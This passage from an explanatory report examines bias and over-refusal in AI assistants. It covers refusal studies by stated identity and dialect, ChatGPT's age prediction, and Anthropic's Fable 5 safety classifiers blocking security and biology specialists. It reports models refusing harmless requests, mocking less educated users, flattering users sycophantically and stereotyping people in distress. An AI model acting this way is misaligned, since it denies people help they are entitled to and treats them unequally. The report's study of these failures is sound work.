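A more suitable method has been used to study other biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions on seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, sways the model. The internal signal associated with following the cue was three to five times stronger in the finished models. If the advice to autistic users is partly sycophancy, later training may have strengthened it. But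 the comparison treats all training after the base model as one step, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of imitating example answers. Running Wohn and colleagues' scenarios on models saved after each stage, as Kou and colleagues did for dialect, could separate the two effects.

Information about the raters would also help. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training, quotes Google's statement that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some of its Gemini data. The statement doesn't mention disability, and the survey notes that it may not apply to the preference data. Readers can't tell from a description like this whether disabled raters were outvoted or never took part.

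If few raters are autistic, most raters comparing two answers to an autistic user's question have to guess what would help. They may prefer the cautious answer because it seems considerate, and collecting more labels from similar people would repeat the same guess. Autistic raters would judge from experience, but recruiting them wouldn't produce one right answer about the drinks after work, since the 11 people Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about that kind of advice too.

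## Who gets refused: stated identity against way of speaking

The assistants that gave autistic users more cautious advice still answered them, but other users may get no answer. An assistant can infer who someone is from what they say about themselves or from how they write, and researchers have tested whether either signal makes an assistant more likely to refuse a harmless request.

### Exam questions with a biography attached

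Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran the best-known early test, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. Each question followed a short biography that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, except in the control runs, which had no biography.

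All three models answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

Only Claude refused less educated, non-native speakers more often than in the control runs, almost 11% of the time compared with 3.61%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused them slightly less often than in the control. One of Claude's refusals told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered the same questions correctly for other people, so the refusals weren't due to missing knowledge. It also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain subjects, including nuclear power, anatomy and women's health.

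Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of the mockery imitated broken English, as if Claude were speaking as the person in the biography. Claude may have failed to distinguish a description of its user from a character it should play.

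The paper suggests two ways preference training could have caused this. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. Both are guesses, because the experiment didn't compare models before and after that training. A language model wrote many of the biographies, which the paper acknowledges were caricatures.

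Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the strongest models of 2026. The nearest follow-up studies people who write in weak English, rather than people who say their English is weak. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate Chinese speakers' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. A second model scored each request from 1 to 4 on aspects of fluency such as vocabulary and organisation. A one-point improvement on one aspect raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest score to the highest on a single aspect would raise it by at most about 0.4 points.

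The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did answer poorly organised requests with poorly organised text. This disadvantages people who want help with a letter because their English is weak. Some of the loss in quality may have come from clumsy translations that left out part of the request. Human reviewers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. Zhou and colleagues measured only quality, so we can't tell from their result whether less fluent users still get more refusals.

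### Six ways to ask for the same sentence

Haq and Saldías (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026) directly compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond in one sentence. They worded the instruction six ways and collected over 24,000 responses. Three versions were in standard English and began with a short biography ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive") that differed only in race or nationality. The other three had no biography and were written one each in standard English, African American English and Singlish.

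Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence at very different rates, out of 2,201 openings per version:

| Version of the instruction | Evasive replies | Outright refusals | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography says Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Biography says White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Biography says Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
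| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that people get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. They think safety training makes models respond to identity words but not to dialect. The table supports only part of this. The AAE version adds dialect to the "Black" version but also drops the biography. The plain version has no biography either, and its refusal rate was slightly lower than the AAE version's. So the missing biography is enough to explain the whole drop in refusals from 28.9% to 5.4%, and there is no sign that AAE itself reduced them.

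Singlish had a lower rate than plain English. But the experiment used only one instruction in each dialect, so something else about the wording of the Singlish instruction could explain the difference.

The gap between the biographies is harder to explain away, because they differ by a single word. Gemma failed on 182 more openings with "Black" than with "White", a difference of about 8 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 706 openings that Gemma completed in some of the six versions but not in others. Within those 706, the gap is about 26 points. Across all openings, adding the "White" biography had a larger effect than changing the word, raising the failure rate by 16 points.

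### What counted as a refusal

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were replies such as requests for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user has to write again to get what another user gets at once. This is a fair measure of inconvenience, and the inconvenience falls more heavily on users who say they are Black.

It is weak evidence about safety training, though, because the openings are fragments and asking for the rest is a sensible reply. Haq and Saldías answer that every version used the same fragments, so unclear fragments can't explain why the rates differ. That works for the differences among the three biographies, but less well for the larger difference between having a biography and not having one. When a salesman introduces himself and says he needs help, the fragment that follows looks like half a message pasted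 in by accident, whereas after a bare instruction it looks like an exercise.

The outright refusals also don't fit the theory that a filter reacts to minority identities. Gemma refused 15 times with the "White" biography and 7 times with the "Black" one, although numbers this small could be chance. Both models ran on local machines without a separate safety classifier, so the refusals came from Gemma itself. Qwen refused none of the same tasks, which suggests that the refusals result from how Google trained Gemma and aren't an unavoidable result of training chatbots.

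### Fewer refusals, slightly more negative answers

People who wrote in dialect also received more negative answers. Haq and Saldías used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to express a low opinion of the people it describes. They subtracted the original Wikipedia text's score from the score of the model's sentence. In the versions with a biography, answers to Black and Singaporean users were less negative than those to White users, by 0.005 and 0.008. In the versions without one, answers to AAE and Singlish were more negative than those to standard English, by 0.006 and 0.016.

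The models seem to soften their language for people who name a minority identity, but not for people whose dialect suggests one. This protection is uneven because it depends on how people present themselves. But the differences are tiny, and no user would notice them in a single answer. It is also unclear who is worse off, since a softer sentence about a politician's conviction may be less informative.

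Part of the difference could also come from missing answers, which have no score. When given a biography, Gemma failed most often on openings about politics and religion, so the answers left to score were probably milder. Haq and Saldías adjusted for each opening's difficulty but acknowledge that this bias remains. Their example is also weak. They write that the dialect versions drew blunter sentences about a former congressman, but Gemma's answer to the Singlish version omits his legal troubles, while its answer to the "White" biography mentions prison.

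All the tasks were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a dangerous request in dialect. The dialect was also artificial. The researchers wrote it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic references, but no native speakers wrote or rated it, and the sentence opening itself stayed in standard English. In the tests of reward models, human-written AAE gave quite different results from AAE generated by rules, and the same could happen here.

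### Playing a person and serving one

Much of the other evidence on identity and refusals comes from experiments in which a model is told to adopt a persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a transgender woman". With a persona in the prompt, the models falsely refused 14.68% of the time when asked whether a text was offensive, 5.64% when asked whether it was polite, and 1.37% when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

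For the offensiveness task, the paper also reports how much the persona added for several models, from which we can work out the rate without one:

| Model | False refusals with a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.02% |

Personas clearly made refusals more common in these models, but the 14.68% average is misleading because two Llama 2 models from 2023 account for about 70% of it. The average for the other 14 models is 5.1%, and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. In a statistical comparison, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas.

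A larger problem is that the prompts required the model to speak for a whole group. A typical one was "Would a Black person classify the following text as offensive or not offensive?" Declining to answer is quite reasonable, because the millions of people in that group disagree with each other. A Black user who wants to know whether a text is offensive would just ask, and might never mention race. These prompts don't test whether a model would refuse that user, which would be a failure of service.

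The pattern across personas fits this reading. "A Black person" drew the most refusals, averaging 14.67% across the tasks, and "a White person" came second at 12.34%, compared with 8.33% for "a Muslim person" and 4.32% for "a man". The models seem to avoid speaking for any race, since a bias against disadvantaged users shouldn't put "a White person" near the top.

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, found much larger gaps in another role-playing test. They asked models to answer a 20-question survey about abortion stigma as each of 627 imaginary women. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused outright. It refused 60.0% of the personas aged 15 to 18, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. It also refused 61.2% of those who hadn't finished high school, compared with 4.2% of those with some college. Refusal rates by race ranged from 8.1% for White personas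 to 75.0% for those labelled "Other".

These figures count a persona as refused if the model declined in any of three attempts. In a single attempt, it refused only 8–10% of all personas, and it refused 17 of the 627 in all three attempts. The groups with the highest rates were also small. "Other" had 40 members, and the template apparently produced the prompt "You are a Other woman", which isn't a meaningful description and may have affected the model's responses.

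Education and age also overlap. The researchers allowed at most seven of the 35 teenage personas to have attended college, so at least 28 were in the two lowest education groups. The stated reason for some refusals was that the request involved a minor, and a model has better grounds for refusing to speak as a 16-year-old who has had an abortion than for refusing to help a 16-year-old who needs it. GPT-5.4 completed the survey for every persona.

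Role-playing refusals still matter to researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents, because the groups a model won't play are missing from the results. But we can't infer much from these refusals about how a model responds when a member of one of those groups asks it a question.

### When the question names a group

A user may also mention a group without saying that they belong to it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested how 21 open models respond to prompts about different groups, using over 7 million prompt-response pairs. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written statements about 13 groups. It refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people.

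In one refused prompt, someone said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The model apparently reacted to a word that often appears near hatred, much as Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), saying it couldn't assist in harming a living being. In this case an identity word did lead to a refusal, and the person refused probably belongs to the group the caution was meant to protect.

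Comparing groups' refusal rates across all prompts can be misleading, because the share of hateful prompts differs between groups. Suppose a model refuses half of all hateful prompts and a tenth of harmless ones. If 60% of the prompts about one group are hateful, it refuses 34% of them, compared with 30% for a group whose prompts are half hateful and half harmless, even though it treats both groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas recalculated each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix. This reduced some of the rates slightly. In Llama 3 8B, no group's rate changed by more than 1.16 percentage points. The figures for harmless prompts about Jewish and Latino people don't need this correction, because they exclude hateful prompts.

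According to the paper, smaller and regional models often treat groups more unequally than "frontier" models. But all 21 models are open and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't include the strongest commercial systems. Size is also not the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5 7B refused only 3.32% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, while the similarly sized Llama 3 8B refused 17.08%. The larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused 1.99%.

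There is also evidence of unequal treatment in the opposite error, when a model goes along with a hateful prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas write that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their breakdown by group only partly supports this. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, went along with 8.99% of the hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, far more than for any other group. In most of the other models, however, some other group fared worse. DeepSeek-R1 7B's rate was lowest for mental disability, at 0.05%, and highest for Jewish people, at 0.59%.

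Across the 21 models, there was almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03), so false refusals triggered by an identity word don't necessarily protect anyone. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences between models to training after the base model, because refusal habits stay fairly stable within a model family. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models. A tendency to refuse could come from the preference pairs or from example refusals that developers wrote, and only the first would be a fault of pooling preferences.

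### "I'm an immigrant" before a cry for help

The newest test resembles real use much more closely. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and put one sentence in front of each, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant". They used nine marginalised identities and four majority ones, with "student", "teacher" and no added sentence for comparison. Six models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every version.

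The study also counted vague reassurances that could follow almost any post as refusals. Even so, refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalised users more often. The models also recognised the risk of suicide and offered crisis contacts about equally often for both groups. The differences between models were far larger, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in about half of its answers and Gemini in 96–98%.

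This is the best evidence that stating a minority identity doesn't generally lead to refusals, and it covers a subject where refusals would do harm. It doesn't directly contradict Haq and Saldías, because none of the six models is the one that refused in their experiment, and a long personal post leaves less reason to ask what the user wants.

The stated identity did change how some models explained the writer's distress. On one set of posts, Gemini blamed the writer's identity, without support from the post, in 4.6% of its answers to marginalised users and 0.5% of its answers to majority users. On another set, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Gemini did this most often to immigrants, in 14% and 34% of its answers to them on the two sets. With "I'm White" in front of a post about worries over rent, the answer mentioned financial worries, but with "I'm an immigrant" it mentioned the writer's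 immigration status instead.

The models didn't treat these people as threats, but they answered some of them by stereotype. The guess that identity explains someone's distress may sometimes be right, and Goel and colleagues point out that an explanation missing from the post isn't necessarily false. But one sentence isn't enough to tell, and the model could ask. The guesses didn't reliably come with useful help, either. The models suggested a support service for their community to gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers in 15–28% of answers, but to immigrants, whose distress they most often put down to identity, in fewer than 3%.

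A different system prompt removed most of the problem without retraining. It gave the models a protocol, developed with a clinician, for acknowledging what people disclose and checking their immediate safety. With this prompt, unsupported explanations fell to 0.3% and 0.8% of answers on the two sets of posts. The models also mentioned identity less in general, so they may now fail to mention an immigrant's immigration status even when it is the cause of their troubles.

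## ChatGPT's age prediction: adults whose habits look like a teenager's

In the experiments on refusals, a sentence or a writing style indicated who the user was. ChatGPT also estimates from users' habits whether they are under 18. OpenAI introduced these estimates on consumer accounts in January 2026, and an adult whose habits resemble a teenager's can get a version of ChatGPT designed for teenagers. This process doesn't use raters' choices between answers, so any harm from it would remain even if OpenAI stopped pooling preferences.

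### From habits to an age category

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. OpenAI doesn't say which topics or hours suggest a minor, or how much each signal counts.

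Neither list includes writing style, though the help page offers its list only as examples. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* says OpenAI sometimes analyzes language, but OpenAI's own pages about the system don't mention this. So we can't tell whether the short, blunt sentences of the woman with the blood-pressure tablets would make the system more likely to classify her as a minor.

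A prediction can override the adult date of birth a user gave at sign-up. Predictions also change, so OpenAI can move someone to the teen version after months on the adult one. If the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, the account gets the teen version. Anyone moved out of the adult version this way receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using the account in the meantime.

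OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the teen version in use since August 2026. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also reminds people to take breaks and steers those who want quick homework answers towards working through the steps.

An adult misclassified as a teenager may hardly notice when looking for a recipe, but might when writing a novel. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT should help an adult write a fictional story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even in creative writing. He added that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents or, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. The same rule could presumably apply to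 an adult in distress who was misclassified as a teenager.

### How often it errs

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age. Neither the company's announcements nor its help page gives an error rate for ChatGPT's system.

The only reported error rate is for minors mistaken for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says the system at times misclassified roughly 12% of minors this way. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be some 12 million people. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* takes the same figure from the same report, so it isn't independent evidence. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

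The 12% figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for minors. A system that misses 12% of minors might wrongly flag one adult in a thousand or one in ten, depending on how well its signals separate the two age groups. There seems to be no public figure for this error, and no breakdown of either error by disability, occupation, language or any other trait. TechRadar describes complaints from "more than a few" adult subscribers, which show that the error happens but not how common it is. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so even a tiny error rate would produce many complaints.

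Outside testing suggests that the system is less cautious than OpenAI's description implies. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers registered some accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after many days. If OpenAI always chose the teen version when in doubt, this contradiction should have triggered the switch.

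On the other hand, the testers were presumably adults, so a model that judged them by their hours and patterns of use may have judged their age correctly. The assessment doesn't give the number of these accounts, so we can't calculate a rate. Torney and Radesky had already listed the detection of teenagers who give a false age among the unknowns in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

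### When being rare looks suspicious

Some monitoring systems have no examples of what they are meant to catch, so they look for unusual cases. These anomaly detectors learn what is typical in a dataset and score each case by how far it departs from that. Investigators then check the highest-scoring cases for problems such as fraud.

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated two groups of people and made one progressively smaller relative to the other. As that group's share fell, its members' outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged them increasingly often compared with the majority.

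A crude detector can make a group look more extreme simply because it has fewer members. Suppose the detector measures how far each person's usual hour of activity is from the average, and one group is active around 2 p.m. and the other around midnight. If the groups are equally large, the average is 7 p.m. and everyone is five hours from it. If the midnight group makes up 10% of people, the average moves to 3 p.m., which puts the afternoon group one hour away and the midnight group nine. At 2%, the distances are 12 minutes and 9.8 hours, even though nobody's habits have changed.

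Removing data on group membership doesn't solve this, because other features can stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Shekhar and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If investigators mostly examine people a detector flags, and developers then train a new system on the findings, the new system can inherit the skew.

ChatGPT's age prediction is a classifier that estimates whether an account belongs to an adult or a minor. OpenAI presumably trained it on accounts whose owners' ages it knew or trusted. Rarity alone shouldn't cause the classifier to mistake an adult for a minor. A man of 85 who asks about hearing aids at five in the morning is unusual, but he doesn't resemble a teenager. The adults at risk are those who are unusual among adults and also resemble minors. They might include a woman of 40 studying for the school exams she missed, or someone with a new account who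 talks about video games late at night. These examples are guesses, since OpenAI hasn't published which adults the classifier misjudges.

Age prediction and alignment methods built on aggregate preferences both treat a person's resemblance to others as evidence about that person. Suppose nine in ten accounts with a certain pattern of use belong to minors. The best guess for each account is then "minor", which is wrong for every adult with that pattern. Data from more accounts with the same signals would only confirm the nine-to-one ratio. If such patterns exist, the failure is systematic. A new signal could separate the adults from the minors, but collecting it might mean monitoring all users more closely.

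OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases makes its classifier more like an anomaly detector. The classifier will often be less certain about someone's age if it was trained on few accounts like theirs, and the rule restricts accounts when the classifier is uncertain. An adult could therefore be placed in the teen version partly because few people use ChatGPT the way they do.

As a remedy, Shekhar and colleagues train a detector to flag the same proportion of each group without changing how members rank by risk within their group. On several datasets, it detected real outliers about as well as ordinary detectors, and sometimes better.

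For age prediction, a fairer goal than equal flag rates is the same false positive rate for adults in every group. If accounts with late-night gaming chats are more likely to belong to minors, the system should flag more of them. OpenAI could estimate false positive rates from adults whose ages it has verified, but it would need to recruit a wider sample, because the people who verify are mostly those the system has already flagged.

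### A low average and a high rate for a few

A low average error rate can hide a higher rate among a small group of adults, as it did with the toxicologists whose questions mentioned poisons. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users, 2% of whom have atypical habits, and 100,000 minors. The classifier flags 1% of typical adults, 15% of atypical adults and 88% of minors, so it misses 12% of minors, as in the Journal's report. The last column shows what happens if the company lowers the threshold to halve the number of minors missed, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

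| | People | Flagged at the first threshold | Flagged at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 882,000 | 8,820 (1%) | about 22,700 (2.6%) |
| Atypical adults | 18,000 | 2,700 (15%) | about 4,600 (26%) |
| Minors | 100,000 | 88,000 (88%) | 94,000 (94%) |

At the first threshold, the classifier wrongly flags 11,520 adults, an overall false positive rate of 1.28%. Atypical adults are only 2% of all adults but 23% of those wrongly flagged. A company reading the complaints would still hear mostly from typical adults, and could easily overlook that the false positive rate is 15 times higher for atypical ones.

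Lowering the threshold catches 6,000 more minors and wrongly flags about 15,800 more adults. The risk of being wrongly flagged rises by 1.6 percentage points for a typical adult and by about 11 for an atypical one. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much the teen version protects a minor and how much it harms an adult.

### A measured case: detectors of AI-written text

Without such figures for age prediction, the clearest measured example of one group being falsely accused comes from AI-text detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made far fewer mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

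The detectors flagged these writers' English because it was too predictable rather than too strange. Many detectors relied on how easily a language model could guess each next word, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose common words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%. Like adults whose habits look like a teenager's, these writers were misclassified because they resembled the wrong group.

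That finding describes the detectors of early 2023 and may not hold for current ones. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because of its low accuracy. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) then described detectors built using essays from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. These were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. The earlier failure was therefore avoidable, at least for essays on a known test. Age prediction is probably harder to fix with better training data, because an adult and a teenager can have the same habits.

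### OpenAI's case for accepting some errors

Altman argues that minors need significant protection from a new and powerful technology, and that their safety should come before privacy and freedom. He admits that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but calls it "a worthy tradeoff". Mistaking an adult for a minor is also easier for OpenAI to correct than the reverse, because the adult can verify their age and leave the teen version, while a minor mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it.

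Age prediction also spares most adults an identity check. Asking everyone for proof of age would, in the invented example, mean checking 900,000 adults instead of 11,520. But it would spread the burden evenly, while prediction concentrates it on adults whose habits look like a teenager's.

Whether catching more minors justifies misclassifying some adults depends partly on how well the teen version protects teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teen version refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals psychiatrists considered warranted. It also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned to offer erotic chats to adults, though The Decoder reports that it postponed them indefinitely in March 2026. If OpenAI introduces them, each minor it mistakes for an adult will matter more, and it will have a stronger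 reason to lower the threshold for treating users as minors, even if that misclassifies more adults.

### Who can prove their age

An adult mistaken for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once an adult has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it, so it can't misjudge them again. Proving one's age is also simpler than proving one's profession, which specialists blocked by misuse classifiers may have to do.

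An adult with a phone and a passport can probably prove their age in minutes. It is harder for people without a current photo ID, because the document must be valid and clearly show a full name, date of birth and photograph. A blind person may struggle to line up a selfie or photograph a document, and someone whose appearance has changed a lot may not match the photo on their ID. The selfie alone is probably used to estimate age from the face, so an adult who looks young could be misclassified again and need the ID after all. OpenAI publishes no figures on how many appeals fail or who gives up.

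Other adults could appeal but don't want to. TechRadar quotes one who would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie. Altman describes conversations with AI as among the most sensitive records a person may have, and it is reasonable to hesitate before attaching a face or an official name to them. Someone who has discussed an abusive partner or their immigration status has more reason to hesitate than someone who asks for recipes, even if Persona handles the images as promised.

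Adults who expect to be mistaken for minors may also be unable to prevent it. OpenAI says that people who don't want it to predict their age can verify it in advance if the option is available to them. But availability varies by account, and the settings page doesn't show the option to people ChatGPT already counts as adults, so some may be unable to verify their age until the system misjudges it.

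Unequal access to appeal could make the original inequality worse. Suppose that 90% of the typical adults flagged at the first threshold verify successfully, but only 60% of the atypical ones do. That would leave 882 typical and 1,080 atypical adults in the teen version. The atypical adults, who are 2% of all adults, would then make up 55% of those left there, compared with 23% if both groups succeeded equally often. Their share would rise only if adults with unusual habits tend to have more trouble appealing, which nobody seems to have measured. Some would have no extra trouble, such as a night-shift worker with a driving licence.

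## Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers and specialist work

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses. A tester may ask an AI assistant exactly what a criminal would ask, and while a driving licence can prove a user's age, it can't show why they are asking. Few people have an innocent reason to make these requests, so a safety classifier that blocks these requests rarely affects the average user but repeatedly stops the tester.

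Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers screen for requests related to cyberattacks and dangerous biology.

### Four categories and a safety margin

That summer, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers should sort cybersecurity requests into. In the table, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses such a flaw.

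| Category | Examples | Policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
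| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack, teaching | Allow, apart from errors |

"Dual use" describes work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly use some prohibited techniques, but it blocks those techniques because attackers gain far more from them.

Blocks in the bottom two rows come mostly from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users.

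Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes two stages of screening. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a second model for examination. The two results together determine whether to block. Someone asking for recipes should almost never reach the second stage, but a security professional probably reaches it routinely, with another chance of a false positive each time.

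### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, 20,000 are harmless requests from security professionals, and the rest are ordinary. Each group's danger scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 5 for harmful requests, 3 for the professionals' requests and 0 for ordinary ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Professionals' harmless requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
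|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 3,173 (16%) | 31 (0.003%) |
| 3.5 | 93 | 6,171 (31%) | 228 (0.02%) |
| 3 | 98 | 10,000 (50%) | 1,323 (0.14%) |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3.5 catches nine more harmful requests and blocks about 3,200 more harmless ones, or roughly 350 for each extra catch. Lowering it from 3.5 to 3 blocks about 1,100 more harmless requests for each extra catch, because few harmful requests are left to find. At a threshold of 3, the overall false positive rate is only 1.1%, but the professionals, who make 2% of the requests, account for 88% of the false positives.

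The lower threshold may still be right. If a false positive costs a user $20 worth of time, 1,100 of them cost $22,000. If each harmful request that gets through has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $1 billion of damage, catching one more is worth $1 million on average. On these assumptions, even lowering the threshold to 2 is worthwhile, although each extra catch then brings about 13,000 false positives and the classifier blocks 84% of the professionals' harmless requests. A cost-benefit calculation can therefore justify blocking nearly everything a small group asks when the possible harm is large enough.

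### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic came close to doing this in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get anywhere else.

It also argues that the text of a request often doesn't reveal the intent behind it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Someone planning harm can describe similar work as ordinary research.

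Anthropic also argues that without a very broad classifier, it would have had to hold Fable back for weeks or months, and biologists would have gone without it then too. This is a good answer to a biologist who complains of being worse off than if Anthropic had waited, but it is less helpful to one who has watched colleagues in other fields use the stronger model for months.

The US government helped shape the policy. On 12 June, it placed export controls on both models after learning of a gap in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results in the report that had raised the concern. It still worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which it admitted would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic's tests were right, the stricter classifier added little protection against attackers despite the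 extra false positives, though it may have helped restore access to the model.

Averaged preferences have little to do with what the classifiers block. Anthropic does pay crowdworkers to choose between answers, according to the system card. But it trains the biology classifier on data based on written rules about what to block, which it revised with advice from experts. Even if every rater were a toxicologist, the classifier would still block toxicology, because the rules require it.

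When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the model refused none of them through the programming interface and 0.34% with the instructions used on Claude's website. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, so they don't measure specialist work in particular. But the results suggest that the classifiers, rather than the model itself, cause most of the problems for specialists.

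### Complaints and missing rates

Specialists were already complaining about an earlier model, Opus 4.7, before Fable existed. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, filed over 30 reports of apparently mistaken blocks in April 2026. The complaints involved security teaching material, structural biology and prompts in Russian.

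*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), from the same month, is a first-hand account of red-team work, which simulates attacks to test an organisation's defences. Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share their work. The classifier blocked the request.

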